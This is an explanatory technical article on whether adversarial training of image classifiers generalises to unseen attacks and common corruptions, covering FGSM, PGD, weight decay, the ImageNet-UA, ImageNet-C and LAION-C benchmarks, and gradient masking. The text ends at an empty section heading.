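# Does adversarial robustness generalise to unseen attacks and common corruptions?

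## Attacks, corruptions and the two defences compared

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can make them give a different answer. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep the right answer when somebody makes such a change on purpose. Engineers can train a network for it, but they must first choose which changes to train on. The network will not necessarily withstand other attacks, or ordinary damage such as noise, blur or fog.

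One example is ad blockers that look for ads in the rendered image of a web page. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) tested seven ad detectors of various designs and fooled all of them with altered ads, logos and page backgrounds. Changing colour values by at most 2 levels out of 255 was enough to fool Percival, a blocker that runs inside the Chromium browser. If the developers retrained on the altered ads, the advertiser could generate a fresh batch against the retrained network. Tramèr and colleagues judged that retraining takes far more resources than attacking and probably generalises poorly to new alterations. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, describe this contest as already under way, with advertisers beating blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. That claim goes further than the work they cite,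 in which the altered ads were the researchers' own tests and the arms race seen in the field was over page markup, where Facebook kept rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" label.

### What an attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, within set limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Without limits, an attacker could change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" just by replacing the cat picture with a dog picture. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model. Ad blockers face such attackers because they run on users' own machines and anyone can download and inspect their code. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals.

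For images, the size of a change is usually measured by a norm, which is a single number. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, contains colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, often rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original, which is also a list of 3,072 numbers. Its L∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list, its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. L0 is the number of entries that are not zero. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attack may make, measured in the norm specified in the threat model.

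In the best-known threat model for CIFAR-10 the norm is L∞ and ε is 8/255, so the attacker may move every one of the 3,072 values, each by up to 8 levels. The choice of norm matters a good deal, as a comparison of two changes to the same image makes plain:

| Change to the image | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
| One value moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

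By L2, L1 and L0 the single-value change is the smaller of the two. By L∞ it exceeds the budget almost 32 times over.

The effective size of a budget also depends on the scale of the inputs. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) attacked CIFAR-10 models with ε = 0.03, which is close to 8/255. But its pixel values ran from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so the attack could shift each pixel by only about a quarter as much relative to the full range.

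### How FGSM and PGD find adversarial examples

Training a network adjusts its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the network assigns low probability to the true label y of input x. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each of the input's 3,072 values. The attacker can compute it by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network.

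The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses this gradient once:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker moves every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, then clips any value that has left the valid range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the clipping step explicitly.

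A linear model is the easiest place to see why such a small change does so much harm. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, FGSM shifts the total by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight, even though each value moves by at most about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout neural network to 89.4%.

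For a linear model FGSM is the strongest possible attack within its L∞ budget. For a network whose loss surface curves, the best direction at x may be a poor one further out, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM trades strength for speed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
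2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back onto the allowed set. For L∞ this means resetting any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with S for the set of allowed perturbations and Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π₍ₓ₊S₎ ( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

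Galloway and colleagues ran 20 rounds with α = ε/10. Without the projection, a value could drift to twice the budget.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested in another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

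The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of each training image that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. PGD approximates the inner maximum, then the optimiser updates the weights. This changes the model, so the next batch needs new attacks.

If the inner maximum in this formula is small for an image, no perturbation in S can do much damage to the model's answer. PGD may fall short of the true maximum. To test by how much, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies on gradients, and they expected it to resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches".

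The experiments behind that sentence used attacks that searched an L∞ box, and the conjecture covers only other ways of searching the same box. An attacker who steps outside the box, by rotating the image or changing a few pixels a lot, is solving a different maximisation problem, for which the formula gives no guarantee.

### Weight decay

Hanson and Pratt described weight decay in 1988, a quarter of a century before the first reports of adversarial examples in deep networks. It is a penalty on the size of the weights:

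min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) ] + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖₂²

Here ‖θ‖₂² is the squared L2 norm of the model's weights (the sum of their squares), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L2 norm in a threat model instead measures a change to the input. The formula contains no perturbation or ε.

The name comes from what the penalty does during training. Its gradient is λθ, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η becomes

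θ ← (1 − ηλ) · θ − η · ∇_θ L

Each step shrinks every weight by the same fraction, then applies the usual update. Galloway and colleagues trained one linear digit classifier with η and λ both set to 0.01, so each step shrank the weights by 0.01%. After 10,000 steps, a weight that the usual update never changed would fall to about 37% of its original size.

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proved that the penalty and the shrinking step match exactly only for plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's gradient, including the part from the penalty, by a running measure of that gradient's past size. Weights with large gradients therefore shrink less than they would under true decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) counts gradient descent with momentum as another exception. Two studies that both report "weight decay" at the same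 λ may therefore have shrunk their weights differently.

### Worst case and average case

A common corruption is damage to an image that nobody optimised against the model, such as noise, blur, fog or other weather effects, and compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard tests for common corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, and distinguished them from tests of worst-case perturbations. Adversarial accuracy measures how a model performs under the most harmful change in a set, while corruption accuracy is an average over changes chosen without regard to the model.

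If each of the n inputs to the linear model goes up or down by ε with equal probability, and all the weights have size m, the expected shift in the weighted sum is zero and its typical size is εm√n. FGSM shifts the sum by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, that is about 55 times the typical shift from random noise with the same ε.

Real networks have a similar imbalance. In the 2019 tests by Galloway and colleagues, a small convolutional network classified 87.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered its accuracy to 79%, while PGD lowered it to 52.9% without changing any pixel value by more than 0.03. Training on random noise also gives weak protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by mixing such examples into training, but training with random noise of the same maximum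 size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

An attack differs from a corruption because it is optimised, though the two can look the same. Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression from the corruption tests so that PGD could tune them, down to the brightness of individual snowflakes. These effects did moderate harm without tuning, much like the ordinary corruptions, but caused large drops in accuracy when tuned.

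### Three kinds of generalisation

A network trained against one attack may not be robust to a larger perturbation budget, another type of attack, or common corruptions. Authors often call robustness to any of these "generalisation", but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A larger budget means the same norm with a bigger ε, such as 16/255 after training at 8/255. Training included no perturbations larger than 8/255, so accuracy beyond that limit could decline gradually or collapse. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) raised the budget in their tests until accuracy fell below chance or the perturbation spanned the full input range. They argued that testing at a single ε encourages designers to overfit to one threat model.

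Each type of attack allows a different set of changes. Sometimes one set contains another, and protection against the larger set also covers the smaller. Every perturbation within the L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so a model that resisted all L2 changes up to 1.74 would also resist the L∞ attack. Resisting the L∞ attack guarantees much less in return, because it covers all L2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, equivalent to one value moving by 8 levels. Many attacks do not fit naturally into this scheme. One logo detector that Tramèr and colleagues tested was designed to ignore small pixel noise, and they beat it by adding up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo. An attack counts as unseen only if the defender did not use its type to train or tune the defence. Kaufmann and colleagues require this, but much of the work on defending against several attacks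 at once does not.

Recent studies test whether adversarial training also helps against common corruptions, which no attacker has chosen. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) measures robustness to L∞, L2, L1 and common perturbations, and *Generalist++* (2025) tests adversarially trained models on corruptions not seen in training. Robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks can move in opposite directions. Galloway and colleagues compared two versions of VGG-19, an image network trained on ImageNet, one of them with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch. The version with batch normalisation included the true class in its top five guesses about 4 percentage points more often under noise, but about 10 points less often under PGD. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also cites earlier findings that, for models trained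 from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlates only weakly with robustness to natural shifts in the data.

### The claim for weight decay

In an appendix to the same 2019 paper, Galloway and colleagues compared weight decay with PGD training and claimed that weight decay has three advantages. It needs no ε, which they called arbitrary because it ignores how far apart the training examples lie. It does not lengthen training, whereas PGD multiplies the work by the number of steps in its inner loop. It is also less attack-specific, and they gave this as their reason for leaving adversarial training out of their own experiments, because they wanted to discuss "robustness to unseen attacks and common corruptions".

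The results printed beside the claim therefore cannot settle it. Most of them come from a linear classifier tested under FGSM on digits enlarged to as much as 112 × 112 pixels. At that size and ε = 0.1, accuracy without weight decay was about a tenth of its value on the original small images, while accuracy with weight decay did not fall. The effect is striking, but it involves only one attack. A smaller test used 100 digits altered so that the true class changes while a classifier's answer tends to stay the same. Models trained with weight decay got 86% of them right, against 74% with batch normalisation. Neither test includes a PGD-trained model, and they refer readers to the 2018 paper for that comparison. The claim's three parts are also independent of one another, since weight decay could take little compute and not depend on ε, yet still protect poorly against unforeseen attacks. Each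 part is tested separately in the following sections.

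## How robustness to unseen perturbations is measured

To score a model on unseen attacks, an evaluator has to decide which attacks to hold back from training, how strong to make them, and how to combine the results. The best-developed test suite for this is ImageNet-UA, which uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kang, Sun and colleagues wrote the earlier version, which OpenAI summarised in August 2019. The later version, by Kaufmann and colleagues, tests models from as late as 2023. It uses different attacks and a different scoring formula, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

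### UAR: comparison with a defence that knew the attack

An accuracy of 30% under an unfamiliar attack could be poor if the attack is mild, or excellent if no known defence resists it. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each model with networks adversarially trained against the test attack. For an attack A at distortion size ε, the adversarial training accuracy ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy among these networks. They all share one architecture and may be trained at a distortion size other than ε, because this sometimes improves accuracy.

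Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) adds up the accuracy of a model M at six distortion sizes and divides by the sum of the references:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

An example with invented numbers:

| | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy (%) | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 245 |
| Reference, ATA (%) | 85 | 82 | 75 | 65 | 50 | 33 | 390 |

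The UAR is 100 × 245/390, or 62.8. The model's average accuracy is only 40.8%, but that is about 63% of what a defender who knew the attack in advance could have achieved. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as such a defender. UAR can exceed 100, since a larger network might beat the reference models.

Dividing one sum by the other is more stable than averaging six separate ratios. At the largest size of the JPEG attack, the best reference network gets 1.1% of images right. A model that got 2.2% right would have a ratio of 200% at that size, despite failing on nearly every image. Those 2.2 points add little to the sum used in UAR, but the score depends mostly on small distortions, where accuracies are high. Averaging the six ratios in the invented example would give 54.6 instead of 62.8.

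mUAR is the unweighted mean of UAR over six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. Elastic warps the image by shifting its pixels smoothly, and Gabor covers it with a striped noise pattern. The mean excludes L∞ and L2 because defenders commonly train on them.

### Choosing the distortion sizes

Testing at a single perturbation size can give the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained against L2 attacks and tested against Elastic, an attack that warps the image. The network appears to resist small warps well, so a test using only those would suggest that the protection against L2 had carried over. Its accuracy collapses under large warps, however, which shows that the protection had not carried over.

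They therefore calibrate the sizes separately for each attack:

1. The smallest candidate is the largest ε at which an adversarially trained network still does about as well as an ordinary network on clean images. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, this means within 3 points of 87%.
2. The largest candidate is the smallest ε that either pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
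3. They compute ATA at sizes that double from the smallest to the largest.
4. They keep the six sizes whose ATA values lie closest, in summed absolute difference, to those of the L∞ attack.

For L∞, the six reference accuracies run from 84.6% down to 12.9%. For Gabor, doubling from 6.25 to 3,200 gives ten candidate sizes, of which the procedure keeps 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. Their reference accuracies run from 84.0% down to 14.6%, close to the L∞ range. Fog matches less closely. At its largest size the reference accuracy is still 64.7%, so the fog test never becomes as hard as the others for a defender who prepared for it.

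The calibration uses trained networks because an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against a strong defence. OpenAI's summary of the early version shows one photograph under the same attack on three networks, with more visible damage the stronger the defence. Someone who chose the budgets by eye from attacks on an undefended network would set them too high.

### UA2: a plain average over eight attacks

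The later version contains nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, with a common structure. Each is a differentiable function A that takes an image x and a set of hidden variables δ, and draws an effect on the image:

x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

PGD searches over hidden variables δ instead of over the pixels. The Wood attack overlays rings made from concentric sine waves, and δ changes the inputs to those waves. The Pixel attack divides the image into blocks, and δ sets how coarse each block looks. The budget ε limits the hidden variables, and a small change in one of them can alter many pixels.

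Kaufmann and colleagues chose eight core attacks for the score: JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor. Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2) is the average accuracy of a classifier f against them:

UA2 = (1/8) · Σ_A Acc(A, ε_A, f)

A UA2 of 20 means an average accuracy of 20%, and adding an attack no longer requires a new set of reference networks. But without references, the score does not correct for how hard each attack is to resist. UA2 also uses only one size per attack, so it again has the problem that the early version warned about. Kaufmann and colleagues partly address this by providing low, medium and high settings, and their main results use the medium one.

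To check that people could still recognise the attacked images, four raters labelled each image from a list of options, and the majority answer counted. The raters were right on 95.4% of clean images and about 91% of attacked ones. Glitch, which cuts the image into horizontal bars and shifts the colours inside each, was the exception at 80.2%, with another 16% marked as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of a model's errors under Glitch may therefore involve images that people cannot recognise either.

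### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and mean corruption error

ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies fifteen corruptions to ImageNet's validation images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects, and four digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10. Every model is tested on the same corrupted images.

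The usual summary is mean corruption error (mCE). If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

and mCE is the average of the fifteen CE values. Lower is better. AlexNet is a network from 2012 without any special defence, so the comparison is with an old baseline, whereas UAR compares a model with a specialist.

Because CE divides a model's error by AlexNet's, the same CE corresponds to different error rates for different corruptions. In the code library MMPretrain, AlexNet's average error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changes of brightness, so a CE of 80 corresponds to an error rate of 71% for noise and 45% for brightness. Some papers average the raw error rates without dividing by AlexNet's, which is equivalent to using a baseline that is always wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow that choice. *CEB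 Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives both figures and notes that research groups have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways. A raw error of 50% and an mCE of 50 are quite different results, and the label "corruption error" does not always show which one a paper reports.

Neither figure separates robustness from ordinary accuracy. Relative mCE is meant to do so by subtracting each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing the model's result by AlexNet's. The ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, so it made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, while corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. The distinction matters for adversarial training, which tends to lower clean accuracy and can therefore worsen mCE even if corruption reduces accuracy by no more than before.

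A corruption score cannot replace a score on unseen attacks. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes random alterations into the training images, had a much better mCE than one trained against L2 attacks (65.7 versus 89.0) but a much worse UA2 (3.5 versus 13.9).

### LAION-C and models trained on web images

A corruption tests generalisation only if the model has not already learned to handle it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained on web images do not meet this condition. They searched LAION-400M, a dataset of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related concepts, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with such images.

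Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another reduces it to bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. The others add digital glitches, overlapping geometric shapes, or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each of the six has five levels of intensity. The task is to sort the images into 16 broad classes, so that people can take the same test as models.

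Li and colleagues cite models' much lower scores on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C as one sign that LAION-C images are less familiar. This is weak evidence, because they set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision network could only guess. They also compared the images more directly using the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when a reference network represents two collections of images more differently. The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Heavier damage would probably raise this distance too, so it does not isolate novelty either. The search results are the most convincing evidence against ImageNet-C.

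The older benchmarks still measure robustness to unseen corruptions for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, provided that the training data doesn't include the test corruptions. The objection applies to networks pretrained on web-scale data. LAION-C cannot replace an attack benchmark, because it too consists of fixed images. The best models matched or beat the best of its 19 human participants on most distortions, but the images were not optimised against those models.

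### Gradient masking and weak attacks

Accuracy under attack is only an upper estimate of robustness, because a better attack might lower it. The best-known source of error is gradient masking, which makes a model look robust because gradient attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist. The model may contain a step that has no useful gradient, behave randomly at test time, or produce gradients too small or too large for an attack to use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. A later study broke thirteen more with attacks adapted to each defence, according to *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

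Some symptoms are easy to check. An attack should succeed more often when it takes more steps or has a larger budget, and an attack with no limit should always succeed, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2021) sets out. Attacks that use gradients should also beat those that do not. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, helps with the last check because it combines several gradient-based attacks with Square, which needs no gradients. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) used AutoAttack for this purpose and found that it lowered accuracy about as much as a gradient-based attack alone. Passing such checks proves little by itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on its well-known checklist.

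ImageNet-UA requires defenders to let the attacker compute gradients, but its best-scoring model, DINOv2, still shows a symptom of gradient masking. DINOv2 is a large network pretrained on images without labels. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, its accuracy under L∞ PGD was 16.7% at ε = 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255, a drop of only 2.3 points for a fourfold increase in the budget. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. When they switched to two stronger versions of PGD from AutoAttack, DINOv2 dropped to 0% at every budget, while the ResNet-50 still had 18.4% accuracy at 8/255. The benchmark's eight core attacks use ordinary PGD to search their hidden variables, so DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7% may also be too high, though the L∞ result does not show by how much.

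A weak search can overstate robustness by far more than this. In another of their comparisons, average accuracy was 74.1% under a random search that tried 1,000 settings per image, but only 7.2% under the gradient-based search.

### Tuning on the test

Defenders may not tune on the test attacks, so the later version of ImageNet-UA sets aside its eleven other attacks for tuning. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

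Li and colleagues deliberately trained a large vision network on the same six distortions used to test it, to show that LAION-C's images were still recognisable. Their results also show how much such training can inflate a score. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%, so it would not have revealed that the network had been trained on the test distortions.

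### Average over attacks and worst case per image

UA2 is an average across attacks, so it can hide complete failure on one of them. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, has a UA2 of 19.2%, but it classifies 39.1% of images correctly under the Elastic attack and none under the JPEG attack.

UA2 takes the worst case within each attack, because PGD looks for the most harmful setting, and then averages across attacks. A stricter score counts an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it:

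worst-case accuracy = share of images i for which the model is right under all attacks A

Worst-case accuracy can be far below the accuracy against any single attack. If two attacks each fool a model on 50 of 100 images, worst-case accuracy is 50% when they fool it on the same images, but zero when they fool it on different ones. The per-attack results and their average are 50% in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. But worst-case accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-attack result, so it is 0% for ConvNeXt-V2-large and at most 14.2% for DINOv2, which is that model's accuracy under Snow.

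The choice between the two scores depends on the attacker. The average suits a defender who expects one type of attack, chosen without regard to the model's weaknesses. The worst case per image suits the developer of an ad blocker, because an advertiser who has downloaded it can try all eight attacks on each ad and publish whichever version gets through.

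## What training against one attack does for other attacks

Training a network against L∞ attacks gives it a little protection against other attacks, because some of the changes those attacks can make are also allowed in L∞ attacks. Any protection against the remaining changes has to be measured.

### What the geometry guarantees

For any change δ to an image with n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

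The first two terms are equal when only one value changes, and the last two are equal when every value changes by the same amount. The perturbations with an L∞ norm of at most ε form an n-dimensional box, also called the L∞ ball. The largest L2 ball inside the box has radius ε, while the corners are √n · ε from its center. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55, so ε = 8/255 gives the lengths of 0.031 and 1.74 mentioned earlier.

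A common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one value by half its range, 16 times as far as the box allows. A change of this length fits inside the box only if the attacker spreads it over at least 254 values. The corners of the box are about three and a half times as far from the original image as the L2 budget allows. Neither set contains the other, so a network with perfect robustness to one budget could still fail under the other.

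Larger images widen the gap. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. Perfect robustness to L∞ changes of up to 4/255 would guarantee robustness only to L2 changes of up to 0.016, even though the corners of the L∞ box are at an L2 distance of 6.1 from the image.

An L2 ball of radius r contains every L∞ box with ε up to r/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions. For an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the largest such ε is 2.3/255, far below the usual 8/255. On ImageNet, researchers sometimes train with L2 budgets near 9.4, which cover every L∞ box up to 6.2/255. The protection L2 training guarantees against L∞ attacks therefore depends heavily on the L2 budget.

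### Larger budgets in the same norm

A larger budget in the same norm is the mildest departure from training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, against L∞ attacks with ε = 4/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack declined steadily as they raised the budget:

| Test budget ε | 0 (clean) | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
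|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 75.9 | 66.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 30.4 |

Adversarial training gives some protection against perturbations larger than those used in training. When Singh and colleagues took a network trained at 4/255 and trained it for 25 more epochs (passes through the training data) at 8/255, its accuracy at 8/255 rose only to 33.2%. The training at 4/255 had already given it most of that protection.

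### Training on one norm and testing on other attacks

Kang and colleagues made the first broad comparison across attack types in 2019. They adversarially trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 and tested them with eight attacks. During training, each attack ran for 10 steps, or 30 for Elastic, with a distortion size drawn at random between zero and the maximum. During testing, attacks ran for 200 steps. The results changed little when they repeated part of the experiment with other random seeds or with 50 test steps.

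The test attacks were targeted, so each had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than making it predict any wrong class, so untargeted attacks would probably have caused more errors.

Attack sizes are given on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, so an L2 size of 2,400 is the same as the budget of 9.4 mentioned above. A UAR score compares a network's robustness to an attack with that of networks trained against that attack, and mUAR is the average UAR over the six attacks other than L∞ and L2.

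| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
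| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Mild L∞ training tripled the mUAR, from 14.0 to 42.3. Past ε = 8, stronger training made the network worse against unseen attacks. At ε = 32 its mUAR was down to 31.8, although its L∞ score had risen from 72.1 to 88.1. Tests using only L∞ attacks would therefore have favoured the ε = 32 network. Kang and colleagues conclude that such networks fit L∞ distortions and generalise less well as a result. Lower clean accuracy cannot fully explain the drop, because the L2 network trained at 4,800 had even lower clean accuracy and an mUAR of 50.5.

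This pattern is consistent with the geometry of the two norms. Even perfect robustness at L∞ ε = 32 would not guarantee robustness at the smallest L2 test size, ε = 150, whereas perfect robustness at L2 ε = 2,400 would guarantee it at three of the six L∞ test sizes. The L2-trained networks kept becoming more robust to L∞ attacks as their training ε grew, while the L∞-trained networks became less robust to L2 attacks once their training ε exceeded 4.

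Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the baseline, but its advantage appears only when a developer accepts a large loss of clean accuracy. The L∞ network with 83.9% clean accuracy had an mUAR of 42.3. Interpolating linearly between the L2 networks with 84.7% and 82.3% clean accuracy gives the same mUAR at that accuracy. L2 training eventually does better because larger L2 budgets continue to help after larger L∞ budgets have begun to do harm. The best mUAR, 50.7, came with a loss of about 10 points of clean accuracy.

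Training on an attack that isn't bounded by a norm ball can also overfit to that attack. When Kang and colleagues trained on Elastic warps, increasing the warp size from 2 to 8 raised the Elastic score from 68 to 91 but lowered the L∞ score from 37 to 31, still well above the 7.3 of an undefended network. L1 training didn't overfit in this way over the range they tried. The L1 score rose from 70 to 87, and the L∞ score rose from 50 to 59.

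L2 training substantially improved the score on every attack except Fog. The improvement extended to Elastic, Snow and Gabor, which look nothing like a small change to each pixel. This can be read as a success, since L2 training more than tripled the network's average score without training on Snow or Gabor. But for each attack, the best network trained on it had a UAR above 80, and often above 90. L2 training at its best therefore closed only about half of the gap between an undefended network and one trained on the attack it faced.

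### The later ResNet-50 results

The later version of the benchmark has no specialists to compare with and reports plain accuracy instead. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on full ImageNet. UA2, the average accuracy over eight attacks, was 1.6% without a defence, 10.0% after L∞ training at 8/255 and 13.9% after L2 training at 5. Even the L2-trained network lost three-quarters of its accuracy under attack, down from 56.1% on clean images.

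The accuracies on single attacks show where the gains come from:

| Attack (accuracy in %) | No defence | L∞ training, 8/255 | L2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

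L2 training leads only because of the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the averages are 10.4% for L∞ training and 10.2% for L2 training. The JPEG attack changes the strengths of the wave patterns that make up each small block of the image. Converting a block from pixels to these patterns roughly preserves the Euclidean (L2) length of a change, but not the size of its largest single component (L∞). This may be why L2 training carries over well to JPEG and L∞ training does not. The mUAR also includes JPEG, so the same effect may have contributed to L2 training's lead on that measure.

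Results on CIFAR-10 also give reason to doubt a general advantage for L2 training. Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 45.8% for L2 training and 41.5% for L∞ training with the standard training set. With a training set a thousand times larger, from a generative model, the figures were 51.2% and 51.5%.

Neither type of training gave useful protection against Kaleidoscope, which overlays the image with randomly coloured polygons and then optimises their colours and edges. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from adding the polygons, before any optimisation. An L∞-trained Swin, a type of vision transformer, classified 71.1% of clean images correctly but only 10.2% of images with unoptimised polygons. Two undefended networks of other designs classified 47.7% and 60.7% of images with unoptimised polygons correctly. Learning to ignore small changes across the whole image doesn't seem to help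 a network recognise an object partly hidden by large shapes.

Across the eight effects, adversarial training raised average accuracy when the attack was optimised but lowered it when the settings were random. With random settings, the undefended ResNet-50 averaged 55.2%, compared with 43.2% for the L2-trained version and 40.6% for the L∞-trained version. Optimising the settings reversed this order.

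### Too much invariance

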